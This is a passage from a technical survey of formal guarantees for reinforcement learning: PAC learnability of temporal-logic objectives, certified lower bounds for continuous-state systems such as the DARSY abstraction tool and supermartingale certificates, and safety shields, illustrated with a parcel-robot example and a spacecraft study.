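The extra 1 is there because the shortest average time may be a limit that no single policy attains. Cutting runs off at H lowers the best success probability by at most ε/2. The learner then finds a policy whose success probability is within ε/2 of the best possible under this deadline. Removing the deadline cannot lower this probability, so the policy is within ε of the true optimum.

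For the parcel robot, with L = 11, the horizon is 240 steps when ε = 0.1 and 2,400 when ε = 0.01. Both are far more than the 11 steps the robot needs, because the argument uses only the average, which doesn't rule out rare, very long runs.

Asadi and colleagues study two-player games in which an opponent tries to keep the robot from its goal. An MDP is the special case without an opponent. One example shows the problem with too short a horizon. An opponent who controls a gate can let the robot try at once, with a success probability of 0.8, or stall, and then the gate gives way with probability 0.001 at each step. Over 100 steps, stalling limits the robot's success probability to about 0.1. With no deadline, a stalled robot gets through with probability 1, so the opponent does better to let it try at once. The game's ECD is 1,001, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives a horizon of 20,040 steps,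 which is long enough to show that stalling is the worse choice.

#### What the distance costs and what it assumes

The number of samples that Svoboda and colleagues' algorithm needs grows as n⁶·|A|·ℓ³/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of states and ℓ is the limit on the ECD. This is polynomial, but for the parcel robot, with 14 states, two actions and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 10¹⁶ samples before constant factors. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

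Svoboda and colleagues also prove that some dependence on the ECD is unavoidable. In their example, the learner must choose between two doors at the end of a walk that takes ℓ − 1 steps on average. It has no information about which door is correct until it has completed the walk, even if it has a complete map of the possible transitions.

They describe the ECD as a parameter that the user chooses. The guarantee therefore assumes nothing about the environment, but the algorithm competes only with policies whose ECD is at most ℓ. If the parcel robot's designer chooses ℓ = 5, always taking the detour is too slow to qualify. The best permitted policy takes the detour about 48 percent of the time and the corridor otherwise, and it succeeds with probability 0.759 instead of 0.8. To know that the algorithm's result is close to the true optimum, the designer still has to know that ℓ is large enough.

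### Reporting an error instead of promising one

The PAC definition requires the algorithm to meet any error the user asks for. Yang and colleagues point out that one can relax this requirement by letting the algorithm report whatever error it has achieved. They count the method of Ashok and colleagues as an example. It runs for a given time and returns a policy with a bound on its distance from the optimum. The bound may be 1, which gives no information. For example, if no door in the lobby has opened, the success probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The interval usually narrows as more data come in, but the user cannot know beforehand how long this will take.

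The theorem does not rule out a lower bound on the success of one fixed policy, which is easier to obtain. An engineer can get such a bound by counting the parcel robot's deliveries over 100 runs of the detour, whatever the transition probabilities are, but will not learn whether a better policy exists.

This works for co-safe tasks but not for invariants, although the theorem treats them alike. Since no finite run can confirm G safe, finite data give no positive lower bound for an unlimited invariant without further assumptions. (For systems with continuous states, even co-safe guarantees usually need an extra assumption, such as a Lipschitz limit on how quickly the behaviour changes between nearby states.)

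### Replacing the formula with a continuous score

The theorem applies to objectives that score each run 1 or 0. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) considers objectives that score each run with a real number, and proves that every uniformly continuous one is PAC-learnable. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

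The proof again introduces a deadline H, which the learner chooses for an error of ε/2. The learner replaces everything after step H in each run with the same arbitrary continuation and scores the result. This changes no run's score by more than ε/2 and makes the score depend only on the first H steps, so an algorithm for fixed-length episodes can solve the resulting problem. If a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy, one can also compute H.

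The 0-or-1 score for F goal fails the condition at every horizon H, because two runs can agree for H steps and still differ in score by 1 if only one of them later reaches the goal. If reaching the goal at step k earns γᵏ instead, the scores of two such runs differ by less than γᴴ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, a horizon of 299 steps is enough.

The result covers discounted reward machines and the discounted objectives that Bozkurt and colleagues derive from LTL formulas. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, though Yang, Littman and Carbin know of no earlier objective that is learnable without it.

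The guarantee applies to the discounted score, not the original formula. With γ = 0.95, the policy that maximizes the parcel robot's discounted score is still the less reliable one, which takes the corridor.

### Optimality in the limit

Palasamudram and colleagues keep the original reaching task but do not assume that any parameter is known. At stage k, their algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as a guessed lower bound on p_min, as the permitted error, and as the failure probability.

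The guess eventually becomes correct, when 1/2ᵏ falls below the true p_min. From then on, each stage has a PAC guarantee if it runs enough simulations. The algorithm considers only deterministic policies that choose one action per state. There are finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, any policy within that error of the optimum is itself optimal.

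After that, stage k returns a suboptimal policy with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm therefore eventually returns only optimal policies, which is a stronger guarantee than convergence, since an algorithm that converges might still return slightly suboptimal policies forever.

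For the parcel robot, the smallest transition probability is 0.1 and the gap between the two routes is 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08. Both exceed 1/16, so the guarantee of exact optimality begins at stage 4, and the probability of any error from then on is at most 1/8. In a building where the corridor failed only once in 1,000 attempts, the gap would be 0.0008 and the guarantee would begin at stage 11. The robot's designer can't tell which of these two buildings the robot is in, and so doesn't know whether the policy from stage 4 is optimal. The guarantee of Palasamudram and colleagues applies only to the sequence of policies, whereas a PAC guarantee would apply to the policy the designer has when training stops.

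They also derive a lower bound on the gap from the numbers of states and actions and the denominators of the transition probabilities. A designer who knew these could, in principle, calculate a safe stage at which to stop. For the parcel robot, the true gap is 0.08 but the bound is about 10⁻⁸¹, which would put the safe stage at 271.

The required number of simulations is just as pessimistic. At stage 4, even if the robot explored entirely at random, the proof would allow for a transition that appears in only one in 10²¹ simulations. The program that Palasamudram and colleagues tested includes practical adjustments to make it faster.

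## Certified lower bounds for systems with continuous states

A planner can store one value for each state of a finite model, but a vehicle's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible states. The Bellman equation still holds, with an integral in place of the sum, but the planner can't solve it by filling in a table. The usual approach is abstraction, which replaces the system with a finite model chosen so that a lower bound for the model is also a lower bound for the system. Other methods search for a single function that proves the bound.

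### Cells, intervals and an adversary

At each step the system moves from x to f(x, u, η), where x is a vector of real numbers, u is a control input from a finite list, and η is random noise. An abstraction divides the space into cells, usually boxes, and each cell becomes a state of the finite model. All points in a cell must have the same label so that the cell determines how the DFA moves. DARSY, the software tool of Badings and colleagues, ensures this by extending every edge of a labelled region into a grid line. It divides only a bounded part of the space. One extra state, the sink, stands for everything outside, and entering it counts as failure.

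Transition probabilities can vary between points in the same cell. A robot at the near end of a cell might reach the next cell with probability 0.7, and one at the far end with probability 0.9. The model therefore gives the transition an interval, [0.7, 0.9], which must contain the true probability for every point in the cell. An MDP with such intervals is called an interval MDP (IMDP). The abstraction is sound if, for every point and every input, the true probability of reaching each next cell lies within the corresponding interval.

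To get a guaranteed result, the planner assumes that after the policy chooses an input, an adversary chooses the least favourable distribution the intervals allow. The adversary may choose differently each time the robot returns to a cell, because the robot may be at a different point in it.

### The max–min recursion

The planner combines the IMDP with the DFA as before and computes

V_{j+1}(s, q) = max over inputs a of min over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · V_j(s′, δ(q, L(s′)))

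Here P(s, a) is the set of distributions that the intervals allow. The recursion, called robust dynamic programming, starts with value 1 at accepting pairs and 0 everywhere else, and the sink's value stays at 0.

The inner minimum takes little work. Suppose that one input can lead to three cells:

| Next cell | Interval | Value | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | [0.03, 0.10] | 0 | 0.10 |
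| Hallway | [0.02, 0.10] | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Delivery point | [0.85, 0.95] | 1 | 0.85 |

The adversary first assigns each cell its lower bound, for a total of 0.90. It then assigns the remaining 0.10 in order of increasing value, adding 0.07 to the stairs, which brings them to their upper bound, and 0.03 to the hallway. The value of this input is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 1 = 0.89.

The result is a lower bound on the real system's probability of success, which can be shown by induction. Suppose that V_j never exceeds the real probability of success from any point in any cell. From a point x in cell s, action a moves the system to the next cells according to some distribution in P(s, a). The probability of success from x is at least the average of V_j under that distribution, and the adversary's minimum over P(s, a) is no larger than this average. V_{j+1} is therefore also a lower bound. Stopping the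 iteration early still gives a valid bound, since the values rise from below.

This argument applies to a policy that depends on the number of remaining steps. DARSY returns a simpler policy, with one fixed input for each cell and DFA state, and such a policy might wait forever, like the robot at the door. Intervals computed from samples happen to prevent this, because no finite sample can rule out a small chance of ending up in the sink. The adversary can therefore send a little probability to the sink at every step, so waiting always lowers the value.

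### From samples to intervals

Earlier tools for this kind of synthesis require an exact model of the system. DARSY needs only a Lipschitz constant L and a simulator that can start in any state. Under the same input and noise, two states a distance r apart must lead to next states at most L · r apart.

For each cell and input, the tool simulates M transitions, which all start at the centre of the cell in the published tests. If one of them ends at x⁺, a robot starting elsewhere in the cell, with the same noise, would have ended no further from x⁺ than L times the distance between the two starting points. A ball around x⁺ therefore contains the end points for all starting points in the cell. The ball counts towards a target cell's lower bound if it lies wholly inside that cell, and towards the upper bound if it merely touches it.

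Suppose that 850 of 1,000 balls lie inside the goal cell and 920 touch it. Wherever the robot starts in its cell, between 850 and 920 of the 1,000 noise values take it to the goal cell. The exact Clopper-Pearson method then gives an interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.95 for the probability of reaching the goal cell, at 99.9 percent confidence.

All the intervals have to be correct at once, so DARSY divides the permitted error β equally among them. With β = 0.001 and 936,000 intervals, each may be wrong with a probability of about one in a billion. This stricter requirement widens the intervals relatively little, because the width of an interval grows slowly with its confidence.

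A cell that no sample reached still gets a positive upper bound, about 0.021 after 1,000 samples at this confidence. If every cell on the map had such a bound, the adversary could send the robot to the worst cells anywhere. DARSY therefore samples in two batches. It draws a box around the results of a small first batch, which shows roughly where the robot can go. It then uses a second, independent batch to compute intervals only for the cells that meet this box, and assigns everything outside them to the sink. The batches must be independent because an interval need not be valid if the same data were also used to choose which cells to count. Using the sink is safe because its value is 0, so it can only lower the bound.

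The method relies heavily on the Lipschitz constant because finitely many samples alone do not determine what happens between the sampled points. If the user supplies too small a value, the balls are also too small, and the certificate can be false no matter how much data the tool collects. Badings and colleagues suggest obtaining the constant from expert knowledge or a worst-case analysis, or estimating it under further smoothness assumptions.

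*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) estimates both the transition probabilities and the Lipschitz constant from data. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the number of samples and d the number of state variables. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data for two variables and 128 times as much for four. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it applies as the data grow without limit, so it is weaker than a bound with a stated confidence for the data at hand.

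### What DARSY certifies

Badings and colleagues ran DARSY on 13 benchmarks, using a laptop with 24 GB of memory. Each bound holds with 99.9 percent confidence. One benchmark is the earlier water-and-carpet task, in which a vehicle moving in the plane must also avoid obstacles. The vehicle starts in the water, and the computed policy takes it to the carpet first. The table lists this result and four others with ordinary intervals.

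| System and task | State variables | States in the model | Bound, 1,000 samples | Bound, 10,000 samples | Bound, 100,000 samples | Time to build the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, water task | 2 | 901 | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 | 25 s |
| Vehicle with a heading, water task | 3 | 127,501 | 0.330 | 0.915 | 0.991 | 56 min |
| Underpowered car, reach a hilltop | 2 | 250,501 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 17 min |
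| Pendulum with Gaussian noise, reach upright | 2 | 40,201 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 4 min |
| Four temperatures, stay in range for a fixed time | 4 | 20,737 | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 23 min |

The sample sizes are the number of simulated transitions for each combination of cell and input. The first vehicle has 900 cells and 40 inputs, so the last bound in its row required 3.6 billion simulated transitions. Computing the policy afterwards took about a second.

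In simulation, the first vehicle completed its task in all 1,000 test runs at every sample size, even where the certified bound was only 0.474. The adversary's ability to send runs to the sink can explain most of this gap. With 1,000 samples, the upper bound on the probability of entering the sink is 0.021, so the adversary can end 2.1 percent of the surviving runs at each step. Over 33 steps, a length that fits the results well, this leaves a success probability of 0.49. The same calculation gives 0.93 for 10,000 samples and 0.993 for 100,000. The hilltop results fit a run of about 105 steps, which would explain why that task needs more data. To reach a given bound, the number of samples per cell and input must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

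Those 1,000 successful runs alone would certify a success probability of at least 0.993 at 99.9 percent confidence, without a grid or a Lipschitz constant. But that bound would apply only to one starting state and to a policy that is already known. DARSY also computes the policy, and its bounds cover every starting cell at the same time.

Loose intervals can also lead to a bad policy, because the planner has no basis for choosing between inputs if the adversary can make all of them fail. For the pendulum with 1,000 samples, the certified bound was 0.000 and the policy succeeded in only 10.8 percent of simulated runs.

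### Why a finer grid may not help

Smaller cells do not solve this problem. In DARSY's pendulum example, a cell is about 0.031 radians wide in angle and 0.08 radians per second wide in speed. With the Lipschitz figures in the example, a sample taken at the centre of a cell spreads to a box of about 0.044 by 0.127. This box cannot fit inside a cell, so the lower bound for every cell is zero. Halving the cell widths also halves the box widths, so the boxes still don't fit.

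DARSY's second kind of model, the two-layer IMDP, adds probability intervals for blocks of neighbouring cells. A block of three by three cells measures 0.094 by 0.24 here, and a randomly placed box fits inside one about a quarter of the time. The adversary must now respect both the cell and the block intervals, so it can still choose which cell of a block the robot enters but has less freedom to move the robot to another block. A block that the robot rarely enters also gets one small upper bound, instead of the sum of nine cell bounds.

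With 100,000 samples, the second layer raised the bound from 0.622 to 0.743 for the pendulum, and from 0.000 to 0.738 for a task of bringing a single temperature to a target range. With 1,000 samples, it left the pendulum's bound at 0.000 but raised the policy's success rate in simulation from 10.8 to 99.7 percent. On most other benchmarks the gain was a few percent or less, and occasionally the bound fell slightly because the permitted error is divided among more intervals. Planning time also increased, from about 200 to 1,160 seconds for the car on the hill.

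Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the usual way of computing transition intervals can give uninformative bounds even without sampling. They assume that the dynamics and the noise distribution are known exactly, divide the possible noise values into small pieces, and compute which cells the system can reach from a given cell with each piece. The usual method adds a piece's probability to a cell's lower bound if the piece always leads there, and to the upper bound if it can lead there. They construct a system and a simple task for which the resulting bounds on the success probability stay at 0 and 1 however fine the grid becomes.

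Suppose the noise is divided into 100 pieces, each with probability 0.01, and each piece can lead to either of two neighbouring cells. Every cell then has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of about twice its true probability. The adversary can therefore put all the probability in the worse half of the cells, even if that half is far from the better one.

A set-valued MDP avoids this by keeping the pieces separate. The adversary chooses between the two neighbouring cells for each piece, so it can move the robot by about one cell, and its influence vanishes as the cells shrink. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the lower and upper bounds then converge to the highest achievable probability, for any finite-trace formula with a deadline. They assume bounded noise and dynamics that satisfy a Lipschitz condition. An algorithm that keeps refining the grid therefore stops after finitely many rounds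 with a policy as close to optimal as the user asked for.

They tested both models on a temperature that had to reach the range from 20.75 to 21.25 degrees within 20 steps without leaving the range from 19 to 22. With set-valued transitions, the gap between the bounds fell below 2 percent after eight refinements, with 1,280 cells. With intervals, refinement did not narrow the gap. The theorem applies to this way of computing intervals, not to interval models in general. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, for example, a program can compute much tighter intervals.

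### Supermartingale certificates

An engineer can also prove a lower bound without computing a value for every cell. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a certificate for a policy as any bounded function whose value at each state does not exceed the policy's probability of success from that state. The difficulty is finding conditions that guarantee this bound and that a program can check one step at a time.

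Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that a policy reaches a target and avoids unsafe states with probability at least p, one needs a non-negative function B such that:

- B is at most 1 in the initial states;
- B is at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe states;
- outside the target, wherever B is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 in one step.

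Since B does not rise on average, a standard inequality shows that the probability of it ever climbing from 1 to 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. The run also can't stay outside the target forever with B below that level, because B falls by ε per step on average and is never negative. So with probability at least p, the run reaches the target before B reaches that level. B serves as both a barrier function and a ranking function.

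For the parcel robot's detour with p = 0.79, the level 1/(1 − p) is about 4.76. Let B be 1 at the start, 4.77 on the stairs and outside the locked room, 0.04 in the parcel room, and then 0.004 less at each step of the detour until it reaches 0 at delivery. From the start, the expected next value is 0.2 × 4.77 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.986, which is 0.014 below the starting value. All the conditions hold with ε = 0.004, which proves a success probability of at least 0.79. Similar functions work for every p below 0.8.

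For a co-safe task, B depends on both the system's state and the DFA state. The target is the set of accepting pairs, and the trap state counts as unsafe. In *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the system with an automaton in a similar way to bound what an outside observer can infer from the system's outputs, also without dividing the space into cells.

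A deadline simplifies the conditions. The certificates in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) can change with time and bound the value function of dynamic programming from below. This lower bound is valid if its value with k steps left does not exceed its expected value with k − 1 steps left, and if it is positive only in the target at the deadline. No ranking function is necessary, because the bound is 0 for a robot that is still waiting outside the target at the deadline.

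#### Certificates for neural policies

Finding B by hand is difficult, especially if the policy is a neural network. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the leading approach, in which B is a neural network too. One program trains B on sampled states until it appears to satisfy the conditions, and a second program then checks the conditions over the whole space. If the check finds a state where a condition fails, training resumes with that state added to the data. The proof depends only on the final check, so the training needs no guarantee.

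Žikelić and colleagues carry out this check on a fine grid. They require B to fall by an extra margin at each grid point, and the Lipschitz constants of the system, the policy and the network ensure that the condition also holds between the points. The method can train a policy from scratch, verify an existing one, or adjust one that fails. They describe it as the first to work for general Lipschitz systems with no time limit, and they tested it on three reinforcement-learning tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves that such a function guarantees a higher probability than the original analysis showed. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous-time systems, including an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, and to tasks where the system must also stay in the target.

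The check usually needs a model of the system. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training on samples and then querying a logical solver, using full knowledge of the system for the queries. DARSY needs only a simulator, but it requires billions of samples for a small vehicle task.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) lists data-driven methods for reaching a target, with or without states to avoid, but none for the wider class of specifications that includes patrolling forever. A co-safe task needs only a certificate for reaching an accepting pair, so these methods cover it in principle.

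### Guarantees against every disturbance

Hamilton–Jacobi methods plan against the worst disturbance within known limits. They determine the states from which the controller is certain to succeed, not a probability of success. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) applies this approach to tasks in which the system must visit several targets in a fixed order, with a separate constraint for each stage.

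The calculation works backwards from the last target. Solving a partial differential equation gives a function h(x, t) that is zero or positive exactly where the system can still reach the last target in time. In the stage before that, the system must reach a state that lies in the second-to-last target and has h ≥ 0. A robot that has to visit a and then b must therefore enter a at a point from which it can still reach b. After the last round, the states with h ≥ 0 at time 0 are exactly those from which the whole task is feasible.

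While the system is running, the controller chooses inputs that keep h from falling. In the first case study, it chose an input every 0.1 seconds, taking 0.009 seconds on average. When several inputs are acceptable, it can pick the input closest to what another controller would choose, such as a controller designed to save energy.

To handle a co-safe formula, Chen and colleagues choose a path through its automaton from the initial state to an accepting one. A run that follows this path satisfies the formula. At each stage, the labels that keep the automaton in its current state define the constraint, and the labels that move it to the next state on the path define the target. They leave out the operator X because continuous time has no next step.

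If one path is infeasible, the designer can try another. Chen and colleagues regard this search as complete for automata whose only cycles are self-loops, but with disturbances it can miss solutions. Suppose the robot can complete its task by visiting either a and then c, or b and then d, and the wind can blow it to either side of a long wall. If a and c are on the left and b and d are on the right, the robot can always complete one of the two sequences, but neither path works for every wind.

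A worst-case guarantee needs no probabilities and doesn't weaken over time, but it depends on the bounds on the disturbance. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the method applies only if its tails are truncated. A worst-case analysis would also report the parcel task as infeasible because no policy guarantees success, even though the best policy succeeds with probability 0.8.

### Why the cost grows with dimension

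A grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. Chen and colleagues solve their equations on such grids and report that their method works only for fewer than six dimensions. Within that limit, it takes a few seconds per case study on a graphics card.

Abstractions grow faster still, because they store transitions. DARSY's benchmarks with two, three and four temperatures use only 12 cells per temperature, but their models have about 21,000, 3 million and 430 million transitions. Each added temperature multiplies the number of transitions by about 144, since there are 12 times as many cells, twice as many inputs, and six times as many cells that the system can reach in one step. At that rate, six temperatures would give about nine trillion transitions. The two-layer model already seems to have exceeded the laptop's memory with four. Going from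 10,000 to 100,000 samples increased its build time almost thirtyfold, from 171 to 4,988 seconds, instead of the normal tenfold.

Neural certificates avoid storing the transitions, but a check on a fine grid, like that of Žikelić and colleagues, still needs exponentially many points.

Special structure in a system can reduce the computation needed. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL*, plan for groups of identical robots with co-safe tasks such as "at some point, at least half of the robots are in region p". If each robot has 100 states, 18 robots have 10³⁶ joint states. But if the robots do not affect one another's movements, the probability that the group produces a particular good prefix is the product of one probability per robot. For each prefix, the planner stores 18 lists of 100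 numbers instead of a table with 10³⁶ entries, and adds up the products over all the prefixes.

The number of prefixes is the new difficulty. The condition "at least one of six robots is in p" covers 63 combinations of labels. Qiu and colleagues merge combinations where they can and drop prefixes with very low probability, and the result is still a valid lower bound. For two simple tasks, memory and running time grew roughly linearly from 3 to 18 robots, whereas ordinary dynamic programming had exceeded the computer's 16 GB of memory on a comparable task. To keep the products separate, each robot must choose its actions using only its own state and the shared DFA state, so it cannot react to where the others are.

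## Keeping a learning agent safe while it pursues a co-safe task

A certificate shows that a finished policy is good enough to run, but a robot learning by trial and error has no such policy yet. It may fall down the stairs hundreds of times before it finds one, which is harmless in a simulator but expensive in a real building.

Designers often respond by splitting the specification. A co-safe formula describes the task and supplies the reward through its automaton, while a safety formula limits the actions the agent may take. Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, state the resulting problem as

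maximise Pr_π(φ_task) subject to Pr_π(¬φ_safe) ≤ p

A penalty in the reward cannot enforce the safety formula during training, because the agent has to violate the formula to learn that violations are penalized. A shield enforces it from outside the agent by blocking or replacing unsafe actions.

### How a shield works

For the parcel robot and the safety formula G ¬u, a designer builds a shield in five steps:

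1. Model the parts of the environment that affect safety. The model can leave out everything else, including the reward.
2. Combine the model with the DFA for ¬φ_safe, which accepts the bad prefixes.
3. Compute the risk of each action in each state: the probability of a violation if the robot takes that action once and then acts as safely as possible.
4. Block the actions whose risk exceeds the limit.
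5. Let the agent learn with the actions that remain.

In the parcel room, the corridor has a risk of 0.1 and the detour has a risk of 0. A shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks the corridor, so the robot learns to take the detour. Here the shield also improves task performance, because an unshielded learner with a discount factor of 0.95 takes the corridor and delivers fewer parcels.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates these steps for grid worlds. In one example, the agent must reach a goal without touching lava, and slippery tiles push it sideways with probability 0.1. The software generates a PRISM model of the environment, and the shield uses the minimum probability of ever touching lava to decide which actions to allow. This shield is called preemptive because it gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every step. A "post-posed" shield instead lets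 the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

### Forbidding all risk or limiting it

Building a shield that forbids all risk requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The shield permits an action only if the robot can still avoid a violation afterwards, whichever transitions occur. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which started this line of research, proves that such a shield always leaves the agent at least one action and blocks an action only when it could not otherwise rule out a violation. The guarantee covers training as well as the finished policy.

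Where every action carries some risk, the shield has to tolerate a little of it, and then it needs the probabilities too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses a relative threshold. An action a stays available if

δ · risk(a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in that state

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. As *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, this rule never blocks the safest action, so the agent always has an action available. But the rule doesn't limit the absolute risk, so if the safest action has a risk of 0.3, the shield also permits one with a risk of 0.6.

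An absolute threshold limits the risk of each action, but not the total risk over a run. Suppose a robot can cross a wet floor any number of times, with a 0.04 chance of falling each time. A shield with a limit of 0.05 permits every crossing, because the robot could always stop after the next one. After 20 crossings, the probability that it has fallen at least once is 0.56. To bound the total risk, a shield must keep track of how much risk the agent has already taken.

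### The spacecraft study

Reed and colleagues applied the division of labour to a simulated satellite that photographs places on Earth. Every three minutes, the agent chooses one of four modes: charging the battery, slowing the reaction wheels that turn the craft, or taking pictures with either of two imaging modes. The task is to take five acceptable images, alternating between the imaging modes:

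F (a ∧ X F (b ∧ X F (a ∧ X F (b ∧ X F a))))

The safety formula requires the battery never to fall below 20 percent and the wheels never to exceed 80 percent of their maximum speed.

The agent receives a small reward whenever the automaton changes state, a final reward on acceptance, and −1 for entering a trap state. The automaton restarts after acceptance so that the agent learns to finish quickly and repeatedly. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding progress weakens the link between reward and satisfaction probability, but they accept this because a reward for acceptance alone was too sparse. The spacecraft was lost in 38.9 percent of test runs with the acceptance-only reward, compared with 1.4 percent with their reward.

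The full simulator has too many variables for a shield, so the shields use a 100-state model that covers only the rotation rate, wheel speed and battery charge. Its probabilities come from 10,000 simulations for each state and mode, with everything else randomised. A shield that forbids all risk never found a safe action in this model, so p was set to 0.05 and three designs were compared. The first limits the risk of a violation at the next step. The second also requires the next state to have a permitted action. The third limits the risk over a longer horizon, assuming the safest behaviour after the next action.

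The three shields performed almost alike. The table shows the longer-horizon shield's results from 1,000 simulated runs of 90 decisions each. "Corrections" is the average number of times the shield replaced an action per run, counting only runs that completed the task.

| Formula used in training | Shield in training | Shield in use | Task completed | Safety violated | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
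| Task only | No | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | – |
| Task and safety | No | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | – |
| Task only | No | Yes | 79.9% | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Task and safety | No | Yes | 85.2% | 0.4% | 3.8 |
| Task only | Yes | Yes | 63.2% | 0.5% | 44.2 |
| Task and safety | Yes | Yes | 73.4% | 0.2% | 49.1 |

No shielded run lost the spacecraft, whereas the policy trained on the task alone lost it in 10.9 percent of runs without a shield.

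The completion rates overstate the drawback of shielding because they also count runs that broke the safety formula. The policy in the top row stayed safe in only 44.7 percent of runs, so it completed the task safely in at most that share. The policy in the fourth row did so in at least 84.8 percent. The second-row policy is closer to the fourth, with between 79.2 and 88.3 percent of runs completed safely.

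Training with the shield on gave the lowest completion rates. The agent was not penalized for corrections and came to rely on them, so the shield overruled about half or more of its choices. Reed and colleagues recommend training on both formulas without a shield and adding the shield afterwards. This requires a simulator because training without the shield is unsafe.

The shielded runs were much safer than the shields guarantee. If each of 90 decisions may carry a risk of 0.05, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 percent, yet about 99 percent of shielded runs were safe. Reed and colleagues suspect that their model is too pessimistic. The guarantee also holds only for the 100-state model, whose probabilities are averages over many different situations, so the evidence that this satellite is safe comes from the simulations.

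### Building a shield from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses both the accumulating risk and the uncertain probabilities. Its shield gives the agent a violation budget for the whole run. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets must not exceed its current budget.

In the earlier case, the detour is closed and the parcel robot may end up on the stairs with probability at most 0.04. The robot needs no risk budget if it is outside a locked room, so the agent can allow a risk of 0.05 if the robot gets the parcel, since 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. In the parcel room, taking the corridor carries a risk of 0.1 and staying put carries none, so the robot may take the corridor up to half the time. The shield therefore permits the optimal coin-tossing policy, which delivers the parcel with probability 0.36. A shield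 that checked each action separately against a limit of 0.05 would block the corridor and reduce the delivery probability to 0.

When probabilities are estimated from samples, the shield uses the worst values in their intervals. After 1,000 attempts at the corridor, the risk of taking it could still be as high as 0.143. With a risk budget of 0.05, the shield lets the robot take the corridor at most 35 percent of the time.

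The paper proves that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits respects the limit for all probabilities within the intervals. It also proves that the shield is minimally restrictive for the interval model. For any policy that is safe in this sense, the shield permits one that earns the same reward, up to an error that vanishes if the shield uses exact worst-case risks. This second proof needs an extra condition if the safety model merges several real states into one. The designer chooses the confidence with which the intervals contain the true probabilities, and if they do, the agent stays within the limit throughout training.

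The method needs a simulator to supply samples before training starts. It also needs either a map of the possible transitions or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have, because samples alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. Without this knowledge, even after 100 safe trips along the detour, the risk could still be as high as 0.036 at 97.5 percent confidence, which is too high for a shield with a limit of 0.01.

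The experiments used three environments, including a version of Pac-Man, and from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. Where a shield existed, the agents met the limit, and their rewards approached those of agents with a fully known model as the number of samples grew. Agents whose shields treated the estimated frequencies as exact often earned good rewards but frequently failed to meet the limit with small and moderate samples. The experiments tested safety on only 15 episodes per run. Even if all 15 are safe, this shows only that the probability of safety exceeds about 0.82 at 95 percent confidence, so the case for the method rests mainly on its proofs.

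Other methods collect the data during training. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the possible transitions are known and recompute the shield as the agent learns their probabilities. They have to decide how often to recompute it and how much the agent should explore while the estimates are poor. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do not use a complete model. Their method learns to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. They report that training is considerably safer than with a shield that looks one step ahead, with the same task performance.

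### A backup policy that takes over

*RECREG* trains a task policy to earn reward and, at the same time, a backup policy only to avoid violations. At step t, the agent takes the task policy's action if doing so and then following the backup policy would carry a risk below ε_t. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. The thresholds ε_t add up to at most the total limit ε, so the robot on the wet floor could not keep crossing forever.

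The task policy also learns that a blocked action is worth 0. Without this correction, it might keep proposing the same rewarding but unsafe action.

*RECREG* has three modes, which differ in what the designer knows:

- With exact transition probabilities, the guarantee applies from the first step of training.
- With estimated probabilities, it applies only after enough visits to every state and action. For 100 states, a horizon of 20 steps and an error of 0.01, the bound is about 400 million visits to each pair, before constants.
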